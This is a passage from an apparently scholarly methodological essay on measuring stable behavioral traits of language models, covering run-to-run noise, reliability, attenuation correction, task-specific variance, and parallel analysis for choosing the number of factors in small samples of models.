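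A factor could account for some of a language model's idiosyncrasies, so idiosyncrasy is not the same as specific variance. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each language model's idiosyncrasies on one property from its idiosyncrasies on the other 13. Depending on the language model, these predictions explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as predictions from another language model's idiosyncrasies. A language model's idiosyncrasies are therefore related across properties.

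The study used one prompt template per property (two for valence), so both the bias and the idiosyncrasy include effects of that prompt's wording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the idiosyncrasies would persist in other contexts.

### Run variance in the questionnaire study

The pooled analysis in Contreras kept every run as a separate row, so the ceiling for the 31.2% is the average reliability of a single answer. This ceiling applies because every item went to the language model in a fresh conversation, which makes the errors independent by design. The seventh answers to two different items, for example, share only a row in the table.

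The figures for individual language models fit this. Contreras computed Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly items vary together, across the 30 runs of each language model on each factor. Of the 125 values, 116 lie between −.5 and .5, and they scatter around zero. Contreras takes values near zero to mean that the answers hardly vary from run to run. But independent errors give an alpha near zero whether they are large or small, so the values show only that items don't rise and fall together between runs.

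Three of the exceptions are exactly 1.00, which independent answers would almost never produce. This may be a default value for scales on which a language model gave the same answers in every run, but that would contradict the statement in Contreras that every item varied within every language model.

The second analysis, which used averages, doesn't show how much of the variance is noise either. Its factors had a congruence of at least .990 with the original ones, and 218 of the 240 items kept the same main factor. But congruence compares the pattern of loadings and ignores their overall size. If run variance shrinks all the loadings by a similar proportion, congruence stays close to 1 even when most of the variance in single answers is noise.

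The unreported explained share for the averages follows from the reliability of single answers. The table assumes that all items are equally reliable.

| Reliability of a single answer | Error variance | Stable variance outside the factors | Explained share of stable variance | Expected explained share for averages of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | 60% | 8.8% | 78% | 71% |
| .5 | 50% | 18.8% | 62% | 59% |
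| .6 | 40% | 28.8% | 52% | 50% |
| .7 | 30% | 38.8% | 45% | 43% |
| .8 | 20% | 48.8% | 39% | 38% |
| .9 | 10% | 58.8% | 35% | 34% |

Other published figures give a rough idea of which row applies. Contreras computed alpha across the 25 language models, using answers averaged over all 30 runs, and found values from .930 to .974 for the five factors. Given the number of items per factor, this implies that items on the same factor correlate at about .53 on average. In the pooled analysis, the squared main loadings of these items average .29, so single answers to them should correlate at about .29. If run variance alone caused the drop from .53 to .29, stable differences would make up slightly more than half of the variance in single answers.

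This estimate is probably too low for the 100 kept items. Their weaker loadings also contribute to the correlations between single answers, and alpha gives more weight to items on which the language models differ most. But the 140 dropped items include some on which the language models hardly differ, and these are likely to be less reliable. A reliability between .5 and .7 seems plausible for the whole pool. In that case, 30% to 50% of the total variance is run noise, and 19% to 39% is stable variance that the factors miss. Contreras has released the responses, so anyone can calculate the reliability instead of guessing.

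The stability of the factor scores can't replace that calculation, because each score averages many answers. Scores from the first 15 runs correlate at .965 or more with scores from the last 15. Each deference score in this comparison averages 26 items over 15 runs, or 390 answers. Even if run noise made up 90% of the variance in each answer and the other 10% were common to all 26 items, the two sets of deference scores would correlate at about .98.

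Some language models, including seven of the 25 in Contreras, return the probabilities of the possible answers, so their run variance can be calculated without repeated runs. If a language model answers 2 with a probability of .2, 3 with .6 and 4 with .2, its expected answer is 3 and its run variance is .4. For the seven in Contreras, scores based on these probabilities correlated at .999 on average with scores based on 30 runs, so averaging over the runs had removed nearly all of the run noise.

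### Wording, question order and answer options

Researchers can also avoid run variance by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a language model's output, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, but that answer can still depend on incidental features of the prompt. A single answer at temperature zero may also represent the model less well than an average of several random ones. In Kriegmair and Wulff, the average of five random ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings than the rating at temperature zero did, by an average of .032. This was true for all 10 models and all 14 properties.

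Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, measured the effect of such incidental features, mostly at temperature zero. They gave personality questionnaires to more than 20 language models in 250 random question orders and prepared 100 paraphrases of each question. The language models usually saw their earlier questions and answers, so question order could affect their later answers. Larger language models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Paraphrasing significantly increased the variation for the four language models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not for the 19 smaller ones.

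A standard deviation of 0.3 is a variance of 0.09, and whether that is a lot depends on how much the language models differ. If their stable positions on a question have a standard deviation of 0.6, the reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the reliability is 0.50. Tosato and colleagues report the variation within language models, which isn't enough to calculate reliability. Their results also suggest that small language models contribute more error to the table than large ones, so a single reliability figure can hide large differences between models.

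Visible conversation history made the small language models less consistent and the large ones more consistent. Reasoning before answering generally made answers more variable. A reliability estimate for one setup may therefore not hold for another, even with the same language models and questions.

Contreras used only one wording for each item. The study also included 60 scenarios in which the language model chose among four possible responses to a user. The scenarios targeted the same 12 candidate behaviors as the 240 statements, but scores from the two formats had an average correlation of −.067 across language models. Repeating either format 30 times could not have revealed this disagreement. The scenarios may measure something else, in which case the disagreement isn't noise, but it still limits the claim to answers in the statement format.

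Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 language models under ten conditions, varying whether the answer options were in reverse order, whether earlier questions were visible, and how they extracted the answers. Their main result held in all ten conditions. Items correlated strongly when agreeing always indicated the same trait, and much less when agreeing with half of the items indicated the opposite.

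### Errors that several items share

If errors are correlated, the factors can explain more than the reliable variance. Suppose each item has a stable shared variance of .20, a specific variance of .30 and an error variance of .50. With independent errors, the items correlate at .20, and one factor explains 20% of the variance. Now suppose the researcher asks all the items in one conversation, and .40 of the .50 error variance comes from a random shift that affects every answer in that conversation. The items then correlate at .60, and the factor explains 60% of the variance (20% stable and 40% error), although the reliability is only .50.

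Averaging over separate conversations largely solves this problem. With 15 conversations, the factor explains 42.5% of the variance in the averages, and only 5 percentage points of this come from error. But averaging doesn't remove an influence that recurs in every run. If a language model tends to choose high numbers regardless of the item's content, that tendency appears as reliable variance across repeated runs.

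In the study by Meyer and colleagues, this tendency was strong enough to look like a trait. On scales whose items all or nearly all pointed in the same direction, the average correlation between items was .61, and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On scales with an even balance of directions, the average correlation fell to about zero. One factor could explain around 61% of the item variance on the same-direction scales, so a high explained share doesn't show that noise is low when the items all point the same way. To treat the tendency as error, a researcher has to count reversed items as repetitions of the measurement, across which a trait should remain stable.

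Averaging over hundreds of tasks also preserves any labeling mistakes that one language model's style consistently causes.

### Correction for attenuation

Independent errors weaken correlations, which statisticians call attenuation. A second paper that Spearman published in 1904 gave a correction for it:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If two items correlate at .30 and have reliabilities of .5 and .6, the corrected correlation is .30 / √(.5 × .6) = .55. This estimates how strongly the items would correlate without measurement error. In a factor model, the correction divides each item's communality by its reliability, which gives the share of the item's reliable variance that the factors explain.

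Researchers can use the correction to test whether noise explains a difference between two groups. For example, *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 14 language models the answers of 272 people on one psychological scale and had the models predict those people's answers on six others. The correlations between scales were stronger in the predictions than in the people's own answers. They remained stronger after correction, so error in the human answers can't fully explain the difference.

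The correction can be badly misleading if the errors are correlated. In the example with a shared shift in each conversation, the items correlate at .60 and have a reliability of .50, so the corrected correlation is .60/.50 = 1.2, which is impossible. With a smaller shared error, the corrected correlation might be .8 or .9, which would be inflated but look plausible.

Correcting a correlation for unreliability can also go wrong if the reliability estimate is based on the wrong repetitions. Suppose two scores correlate at .40 and both have the reliabilities from Kishore's simulation. Correcting with the agreement between runs (.93) gives .43, while correcting with the generalizability coefficient (.74) gives .54.

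Finally, the corrected value is only as precise as the reliability estimate. Contreras corrects the correlation between self-reported verbosity and human ratings from .40 to .71, using an estimated reliability of .31 for the ratings. A reliability of .50 would have given .57, and one of .20 would have given .90. Even a precise correction applies only to measurements without error, so the uncorrected communality is the appropriate value for predicting a single answer from a factor.

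## Stable behavior that the shared dimensions miss

If single answers in Contreras have a reliability between .5 and .7, then 19% to 39% of the variance is stable behavior outside the five factors. Kriegmair and Wulff found that stable idiosyncrasies made up a comparable share, 16.9%, of the variance in language models' ratings of words. Stable behavior outside the shared factors can come from several sources, which have different consequences for describing or predicting a language model's behavior.

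### Four kinds of stable remainder

A language model's residual on an item is the part of its score that the factors don't predict. A residual that is only noise changes from run to run, so if a model's residual recurs, researchers can check whether it is related to other items, to the situation or to the factors.

In the simplest case, the remainder is specific variance, so an item's residual recurs in new runs and new wordings but doesn't correlate with any other item's residual. Whether variance is specific depends on which items are on the list. Suppose some language models end nearly every answer with a question, and only one item measures this. If the researcher adds a second item about closing questions, the two residuals will correlate.

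An interaction between language model and situation can produce stable differences that an overall average hides. Suppose one language model refuses 30% of medical questions and 10% of legal ones, and another does the reverse. Both refuse 20% on average. If the researcher scores the two fields separately, the difference between the models appears each time, but in opposite directions for the two fields. It may also appear in other items from the same field. For example, the first model might also hedge more about medicine.

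Small factors left out of the factor model produce correlated residuals in small groups of items. A missed factor on which three items load at .4 would add only 3 × .16 = .48 to the sum of the communalities, or 0.2% of the variance in a table of 240 items. Fifty such factors would account for 10%, although each would be easy to overlook.

Finally, the relation between a factor and an item may be curved. Suppose language models at both extremes of guardedness ask few clarifying questions, while those in the middle ask many. If the models are spread evenly around the middle, the correlation between guardedness and asking questions is zero, and so is the item's communality, even if guardedness completely determines the behavior. A plot of the residuals against the factor scores would show the curve.

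Clusters can also be hard to recognize in a linear analysis, because it may represent a few unusual language models as a dimension. Zhao and colleagues' absolutist factor reflects words such as "not" and "never". Most language models score near the average on it, but Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B score 4.18, 3.49 and 2.82 standard deviations above the average. These three account for almost half of the variance in the scores. Saying that three language models use many negations may describe the data as well as a continuous trait does.

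### Traits and situations in personality research

Psychologists have long argued about how much human behavior depends on the situation. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that it does so heavily enough that broad traits predict behavior poorly. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of his evidence, correlations seldom exceed .30, either between a trait measure and behavior in a particular situation or between behavior in two different situations.

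A trait measure that correlates with a behavior at .30 explains 9% of the behavior's variance, but if two behaviors correlate at .30 because they depend equally on one trait, that trait explains 30% of the variance in each.

Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that averaging over many occasions reveals stable differences between people. Both positions can be correct. If behaviors in different situations correlate at .30, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that an average over ten situations correlates at .81 with an average over ten others. Yet 70% of the variance in behavior in any one situation is still unrelated to the general tendency.

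Averaging removes stable reactions to particular situations along with the noise. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that these reactions form a signature for each person, a set of "if this situation, then that behavior" patterns. Someone who wants to know how a person behaves in general can ignore the signature, but it may matter more than the trait for predicting behavior in one particular situation.

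### Nuances below the level of traits

A related debate about single questionnaire items grew out of a puzzle described in *What personality scales measure* (McCrae and Mõttus, 2019). A scale's retest reliability, the correlation between scores on two occasions, is almost always higher than its internal consistency, which depends on how strongly its items correlate with each other. Retest reliability also better predicts which scales are heritable, stable over the years and consistent across observers.

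McCrae (2015), in *A More Nuanced View of Reliability*, proposed that a scale's retest reliability differs from its internal consistency because item-specific variance recurs on retesting but contributes nothing to internal consistency. For example, a scale for angry hostility has one item about bitterness and resentment and another about a quick temper. Two people with the same total score can differ on both items, and these differences may last. McCrae calls such narrow characteristics nuances.

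Mõttus and colleagues first tested this idea in 2017 with German twins. Mõttus, Sinick and colleagues repeated the tests in *Personality characteristics below facets* (2019) with 6,287 people from six other countries. The questionnaire had 240 items measuring 30 narrow traits called facets. The researchers predicted each item from all 30 facet scores, leaving the item out of its own facet, and kept the residual. They then tested whether the residuals behaved like traits.

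| Property | Sample | Median for raw items | Median for residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between self-ratings and ratings by someone who knows the person | 709 Czechs | .29 | .13 |
| Correlation between two occasions, on average about 15 years apart | 1,336 Americans | .37 | .23 |
| Heritability | About 4,200 twins from Australia, Canada, Denmark and Japan | .24 | .14 |

The figures for residuals are low partly because a residual contains all the error in a single answer. But items whose residuals showed more agreement in the Czech sample also tended to have more stable residuals in the American sample and more heritable ones among the twins, with rank correlations of .42 to .46, a pattern that noise could not produce. *Nuanced HEXACO* (Henry, Baker and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to a questionnaire based on six broad traits instead of five and adjusted its estimates for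 the unreliability of single items.

Nuances predict outcomes weakly. Mõttus and colleagues correlated the residuals with body mass index and found a median absolute correlation of .02. Two of five specific hypotheses from the 2017 study held up. One concerned the item "Overeats favorite foods", which would plausibly correlate with body weight under any theory of personality. Still, associations found in one group of people significantly improved the prediction of body mass index in another group, beyond what the broader traits achieved.

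Because the facet scores contain error, subtracting what they predict leaves some facet variance behind, but this effect is probably too small to explain the results. If an item loads on its facet at .6 and the facet score has a reliability of .75, the leftover variance makes the two raters' residuals correlate at only .03, compared with the observed median of .13. This is true even if both raters perceive the facet identically, as long as the errors in their facet scores are independent.

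The 30 facets may also be the wrong ones. *50 Facets of a Trait*, a critique of such trait hierarchies, argues that factor analysis hasn't confirmed that the items group as the hierarchies assume. If the questionnaire contains facets that the 30 leave out, the residuals include further small factors as well as nuances. Mõttus and colleagues partly allow for this, suggesting that a nuance may belong to a bundle of very similar items. Either way, the variance is stable and the broad traits don't capture it.

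The most important objection for language models is that a stable residual can be a stable error. McCrae and Mõttus estimate that 42% of the variance in an average facet scale reflects the person's actual traits and 39% reflects lasting biases of the particular rater. They also mention someone who consistently misunderstands a word. That person's answers look random on one occasion but recur on the next, as a nuance would. Agreement between raters helps rule this out because two people are unlikely to misunderstand the same word in the same way. To check for such errors in a language model, a researcher would need to paraphrase the item, or observe the behavior as well as asking about it.

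### Differences between tasks

Zhao and colleagues drew on both sides of the debate between Mischel and Epstein to screen agent behavior. They adapted their test of consistency across tasks from this literature and set its threshold at .30 because human consistency seldom exceeds that figure.

Of the 179 features that were stable within a task, 61 (about a third) failed the consistency test, so they distinguish language models differently depending on the task. Noise is unlikely to explain many of these failures, because even at a reliability of .70, the minimum for counting as stable, a true correlation of .50 between tasks would appear as .35, above the test's threshold.

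The published figures also show how much the task matters for the 79 features that passed the whole screening. Let σ²(m) be the variance in a language model's general tendency, σ²(mt) the variance in its stable deviations on particular tasks, and σ²(e) the error variance in its average for one task. Approximately,

stability = [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)] / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt) + σ²(e)]

consistency = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt) + σ²(e)]

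Dividing consistency by stability gives σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt)], the share of stable variance that is general across tasks. This ratio averages .52 over the 79 features, so nearly half of the stable variance between language models on a given task is specific to that task, even though the screening selected features for consistency.

Some of the variation counted as language models' reactions to the task may have other causes. The language models often ran in different harnesses and on different benchmarks within the same kind of task, and Zhao and colleagues removed only the average effect of each task and harness. If a language model works unusually well with one harness, the calculation counts this as a reaction to the task.

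The table below compares the ratio with the communality.

| Feature | Stability within a task | Consistency across tasks | General share of stable variance | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of "we" | .99 | .71 | .72 | .87 |
| Share of actions labeled reflection | .90 | .71 | .79 | .35 |
| Share of actions labeled planning | .96 | .52 | .54 | .89 |
| Words of assent, such as "yes" | .95 | .48 | .51 | .17 |
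| Share of actions labeled retrieval | .94 | .31 | .33 | .54 |

Reflection is the most consistent of the 31 functional features, but the planful and deliberate factors explain only 35% of its variance. The four linguistic factors explain only 17% of the variance in words of assent, which are also stable and fairly consistent. A feature can therefore have a low communality without being especially noisy. An agent's scores on planful and deliberate would be a poor guide to how often it reflects, although reflection may be one of its most general habits.

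The reflection result is open to the same doubt as human nuances because the labels depend on a single rater, GPT-OSS-120B. In the check on 56 steps, a person found reflection in six and GPT-OSS-120B found it in two, with agreement slightly below chance (a kappa of −.06). The pattern that recurs across tasks may be reflection or a writing style that GPT-OSS-120B tends to label as reflection. The words of assent avoid this problem because a program counts them.

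### Personas and kinds of request

A system prompt that assigns a persona is another kind of situation. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge each other's answers by a written list of values, without knowing which one had written each answer. They then calculated a trust score for each language model, giving more weight to judges with high scores. In one experiment, they combined five language models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored the 25 combinations on kindness. They report that the persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the language model 21%.

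However, the 79% includes error and any interaction between persona and language model, as well as the effect of the persona itself. The researchers calculated the variance among the five language models' average scores, which gave the 21%, and attributed all the variation within each language model to the persona. The 79% is therefore consistent with either of two cases. If personas alone explained 75% of the variance, the language models would keep roughly the same order under every persona. If personas explained 45% and the interaction most of the rest, the kindest language model under one persona might be among the least kind under another.

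The 21% alone is also not enough to show that language models have dispositions that persist across personas. If all 25 scores were random numbers, differences between the language models' mean scores would still account for 17% of the variance on average. The scores are based on many comparisons and are surely not random, but separating the effects of the persona, the language model and their interaction would make the result much easier to interpret.

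The kind of request also changes how the language models compare. Chang and colleagues scored five of them on kindness with questions from Reddit, and again with the opening messages of conversations between volunteers and chatbots. Grok 4 rose from fourth place on the Reddit questions to second on the opening messages, and GPT 4.1 fell from third to last. The two sets of scores correlate at .44, although five language models are too few for a precise estimate. Scores on a set of moral dilemmas about AI correlate with the Reddit scores at .76.

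A larger run with 37 language models suggests there may also be many small dimensions. Chang and colleagues represented each language model's answers, and each judge's priorities, as positions in a space with a chosen number of dimensions. Adding dimensions improved predictions of new judgments until there were about 30. Some of these probably describe how judges interpret kindness rather than how language models behave, but a space with only two or three dimensions clearly missed something that recurred in new data.

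### Safety in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated general and specific effects explicitly. They tested 16 language models, most of them with four settings for the randomness of their output, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration received 315 prompts asking for harmful help, in ten languages and ten times each, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The probability that configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

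P(safe) = logistic(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θⱼ is the configuration's general safety, and δⱼL is its deviation from that level in language L. βᵢ is the prompt's difficulty in English, γL is the language's general difficulty, and τᵢL is the prompt's extra difficulty in that language. The factor αᵢ controls how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

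The language and the category of harm explain only 8.2% of the variance in the specific difficulties, τ. Little of the remaining 91.8% is noise, since estimates from two halves of the data correlate at .904. Including τ also improves the prediction of responses. With τ, the equation gives a safe response a higher probability than an unsafe one 94.0% of the time, compared with 88.8% without it and 50% by chance.

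But τ varies between prompts and languages, not between language models, so the 91.8% isn't an estimate of how much a trait profile misses. Some of that 91.8% is also specific to the test materials. The most extreme values come from a prompt about hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming a car. Answering the mistranslated question is harmless, but the answers make the original prompt look unusually dangerous in Bengali. This is like a person misreading a word, except that the mistake is in the item and affects every language model.

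The interaction δ is more relevant here because it describes differences between language models. It hardly depends on the randomness settings, and configurations of the same language model have similar values (the intraclass correlation is .977, where 1 would mean that all the variance lies between language models). For example, the Grok configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, while GPT configurations were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the prompts in three of the less common languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and found that correcting for misunderstood prompts changed its unsafe response rates by less than one percentage point.

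In the same responses, the first factor's eigenvalue is more than seven times as large as the second's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which is reasonable for comparing language models across many prompts. But a single safety score would hide that Grok is less safe in English than in Bengali.

### Testing a behavior directly

When the stable remainder is large, a profile of five or six traits omits real behavior. Suppose an item has a reliability of .60 and a communality of .30. Predictions from a language model's exact position on every factor would correlate with its stable tendency on that item at √(.30/.60) = .71. A single run of the item would correlate with that tendency at √.60 = .77, and an average of three runs at .90. More questions about other behaviors could make the factor scores more precise, but could not raise their correlation with this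 tendency above .71.

A researcher who needs to know whether an agent deletes files without asking should therefore test that directly instead of inferring it from a high caution score. The right approach depends on why the shared dimensions miss the behavior. If the variance is specific to one item, running that item a few times in several wordings may be enough. If the behavior depends on the situation, the test has to cover the tasks, languages and system prompts in which people will use the language model, because a good result in English may not hold in Swahili. Additional small factors can justify adding scores to a model's profile if those factors recur in new data. A curved relation between a factor and a behavior requires a different equation, and a cluster of similar language models may be easier to describe by naming the models in it.

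## Telling a weak factor from chance when few language models are compared

Factor analysis looks for groups of correlated items, and it finds them even in random numbers. When few language models are compared, these accidental factors can explain as much variance as the published ones. If two items are unrelated, their correlation across 25 language models is zero on average but has a standard deviation of .20. A pool of 240 items contains 28,680 pairs, so if all the items were unrelated, about 1,360 pairs would still correlate beyond ±.40.

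### Parallel analysis

John Horn proposed the standard safeguard in *A Rationale and Test for the Number of Factors in Factor Analysis* (1965). Many researchers kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because unrelated items would all have eigenvalues of exactly 1 in an infinitely long table. In a short table, chance pushes some eigenvalues above 1 and others below it. Parallel analysis measures how far:

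1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of the same size with unrelated random numbers, then calculate and sort its eigenvalues.
3. Repeat the second step many times and note a benchmark for each position, such as the average or the 95th percentile.
4. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the benchmark for the largest, the second with the second, and so on. Keep factors until one falls short.

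Zhao and colleagues used the 95th percentile of 500 random tables, with estimated communalities on the diagonal. Another version, described in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017), shuffles each column of the real data separately instead of simulating new data. This destroys the correlations but preserves each item's distribution. By default, a factor has to beat all 19 shuffles, so the largest component of pure noise passes about one time in 20.

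Parallel analysis was purely empirical until *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proved that it reliably selects large factors in certain tables with many columns but misses smaller ones. One reason is that shuffling preserves all of an item's variance, including the part that came from a large factor. The shuffled table therefore contains more noise than the real one, and a small factor must exceed a threshold that is too high. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing, and their remedy is to remove each large factor before testing for the next. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), existing versions of parallel analysis are still sensitive to large factors.

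Parallel analysis can also fail because of simple computational errors. For two personality questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues report that it kept 30 dimensions from 31 language models, which is the most that 31 rows of data can have. A correct parallel analysis could hardly keep them all, because the real and random eigenvalues have the same sum, so the real ones can't be larger at every position. The program may have counted eigenvalues that were zero apart from rounding error. The 47.1% is unaffected because it uses only the first dimension of each questionnaire.

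### How large the components of pure noise are

A table with 25 rows has at most 24 components once the analyst subtracts the column averages. These 24 components account for all the variance of 240 standardized items, so their eigenvalues average 10 even if no two items are related. The average component then explains 4.2% of the variance, and the largest explains considerably more.

Random matrix theory gives a formula for the largest. With N rows and p unrelated standardized items, the largest eigenvalue is close to

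(1 + √(p/N))²

For 25 language models and 240 items, the largest eigenvalue expected from pure noise is (1 + √9.6)² = 16.8, or 7.0% of the variance. This formula assumes a large table, but it is close here, since a finer approximation gives an average of 16.6. About one random table in 20 would exceed 18. The next four eigenvalues fall from about 15 to 13, so the five largest components of pure noise together explain roughly 30% of the variance.

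| Analysis | Rows × columns | Largest component of pure noise | Reported dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 25 × 240, if averaged over runs | 7.0% | 8.0%, 7.8%, 5.5%, 5.0%, 4.9% (single runs) |
| Zhao and colleagues, functional | 80 × 31 | 8.5% | 43%, 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues, linguistic | 80 × 48 | 6.6% | 28%, 19%, 17%, 7% |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 × 45 | 8.4% | 47.1%, 12.0%, 6.8% |

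Chance does not plausibly explain the planful and deliberate factors or the first component in Plisiecki and colleagues. The absolutist factor, with 7% of the variance, is marginal by this standard, but the standard is too strict for a fourth factor because the first three linguistic factors already explain 64% of the variance. If the remaining 36% were pure noise, its largest component would explain only about 2.4% of the total. The same adjustment lowers the benchmark for the third component in Plisiecki and colleagues from 8.4% to about 3.5%, so its 6.8% may be more than noise.

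The random tables in Zhao and colleagues contain normally distributed numbers, so they lack extreme scores like the few on which the absolutist factor depends. Claude Opus 4.5 also appears to be listed twice in the scores, once with its release date in the name and once without. The two entries score −0.66 and 2.38 on absolutist, a difference of three standard deviations, but differ by at most 0.7 on the other five factors. If both entries are the same language model, its absolutist score depends heavily on which trajectories were in the data.

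### The 31.2% and the 30%

The 30% for pure noise is uncomfortably close to the 31.2% in Contreras. The noise figure is for principal components, while Contreras extracted factors, but with this many items that difference lowers the noise figure by only one or two percentage points. Because of the rotation, the factors' individual shares of 8.0% to 4.9% can't be compared one by one with those of the noise components.

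The pooled runs matter much more. The 30% applies to a table of averages, whereas the 31.2% is a share of the variance in single answers, which also contain run noise. If the language models had stable answers but the items were unrelated, the five largest components would explain only 17% to 22% of the variance in single answers, given the reliability of .5 to .7 estimated earlier for a single answer. In a table of averages, the five factors should explain 43% to 59% of the variance, against 30% for noise. By either comparison, the factors in Contreras explain clearly more than chance would. Chance could match the 31.2% only if the answers contained almost no run noise.

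The high internal consistency of the scales is weaker evidence than it seems. In a random table of 25 rows and 240 columns, about 30 items would load at .40 or higher on the first component. Once those with negative loadings are reversed, the items would correlate with each other at about .26, only because the researcher selected them for loading on the same component. Twenty such items would form a scale with a Cronbach's alpha of .88. The scales in Contreras exceed this, with alphas of at least .930 and items that correlate roughly twice as strongly as those in the random table.

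The content of the items is also evidence against chance. The factor analysis had no information about which candidate behavior each item describes. Yet five of the 10 items on the boldness factor come from the set of 20 on creativity, and six of the 16 on the guardedness factor come from the set on refusing requests. If items joined factors at random, a single set would contribute that many less than 1% of the time. This does not explain why the items correlate.

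### Why parallel analysis suggested 19 factors

Contreras attributed most of the 19 factors from parallel analysis to the method of measurement, since each had at most three items with high loadings. A simpler explanation is the number of rows, because parallel analysis uses random tables of the same size as the real one, which had 375 rows from only 25 language models. Weighting each run by 1/15 doesn't correct this, because equal weights leave the correlations unchanged.

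Contreras doesn't report how many rows the random tables had, but another test in the paper provides a clue. Bartlett's test asks whether all the correlations among the items could be zero. Its statistic is a positive number multiplied by

N − 1 − (2p + 5)/6

With 240 items, this multiplier is about −57 for 25 rows and 293 for 375 rows. The reported statistic, 90,083.8, is positive, so this test must have treated runs as separate observations. Parallel analysis probably did the same.

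If so, finding 19 factors is not surprising. Suppose again that the items are unrelated and that single answers have a reliability of .6. Each of the 25 language models repeats its peculiarities in all 15 runs, and these produce 24 components in the pooled table, with eigenvalues from about 3 to 11. In random tables of 375 rows, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.2 and the 24th about 2.3. Parallel analysis would therefore keep all 24 components, even though there are no factors.

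A comparison with random tables of 25 rows is very unlikely to have led to 19 factors. The 19 largest eigenvalues of such tables account for about 87% of the variance, so those of the real data would have had to account for more. That would leave less than 13% for everything else, including nearly all the run noise, which alone probably makes up 30% to 50% of the variance.

The 19 is therefore not evidence that Contreras kept too few factors. But this also means the choice of five rests on comparing the fit, replication and interpretability of solutions with five to nine factors, not on a test against chance. A parallel analysis of the 25 × 240 table of averages would provide such a test, and it could be run with the released responses.

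### How strong a factor has to be

A real factor can be too weak to stand out from noise. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved in 2005 that there is a sharp threshold for this, and Paul (2007) worked out what happens to the eigenvalue and the loadings above it. Let ℓ be a factor's true eigenvalue, meaning the one it would have in a table with an unlimited number of language models, and let γ = p/N. The factor produces a distinct eigenvalue only if

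ℓ > 1 + √γ

Above the threshold, its eigenvalue in the actual table is approximately

ℓ × (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

and the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is

[1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²] / [1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)]

For 25 language models and 240 items, the threshold is 4.1. Suppose 20 items load on one factor at .4 and the other 220 are unrelated to it. The 20 items correlate with each other at .4² = .16, so the factor's true eigenvalue is 1 + 19 × .16 = 4.04, just below the threshold. The largest eigenvalue in the table would be about 16.8 with or without this factor, and the first component would point in an essentially random direction.

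A factor with a true eigenvalue of 10, which 18 items correlating at .53 would produce, is above the threshold and therefore detectable. Its eigenvalue in the table would be 10 × (1 + 9.6/9) = 20.7, so it would seem to explain 8.6% of the variance, about twice the true 4.2%. The estimated direction would have a cosine of only .65 with the true one, so many of the estimated loadings would be wrong.

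| Language models | Largest noise eigenvalue with 240 items | Detection threshold | Observed eigenvalue when the true one is 10 | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.8 | 4.1 | 20.7 | .65 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 15.3 | .78 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 12.7 | .88 |
| 250 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 11.1 | .94 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 10.3 | .99 |

These formulas apply to principal components and assume that noise affects all items equally, so they are only a guide for factor analysis, but they show that some factors are too small to detect with few language models. For example, a factor on which three items load at .4 has a true eigenvalue of 1.32, and separating it from noise in a pool of 240 items would take more than 2,300 language models. If the stable behavior outside the five factors in Contreras consists of many factors this small, no analysis of 25 language models could identify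 them.

Unrelated items also make a factor harder to detect. If a researcher analyzed only the 20 items with loadings of .4, the threshold would fall from 4.1 to 1.9, and the factor's eigenvalue of 4.04 would be well above it. This works only if the researcher chooses the 20 items in advance, for example by their content. Choosing them by their loadings in the same data would repeat the problem with the random table, where selected noise items formed a consistent scale.

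### Simulations with weak factors and small samples

Psychologists have studied the same problem by simulating data with known factors and checking how well factor analysis recovers them. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999) found that no single minimum sample size is valid, because the number needed depends on the communalities and on how many items measure each factor. With communalities above .6 and several items per factor, 60 respondents could be enough. With communalities around .5, they advised 100 to 200, even for factors with many items. With low communalities and many factors with only a few items each, they advised well over 500.

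In *Exploratory Factor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes*, De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa (2009) found that factor analysis could recover the factors from well under 50 respondents if loadings were high, factors were few and items were many. Small departures from the ideal, such as correlated factors or unequal loadings, did not necessarily prevent recovery.

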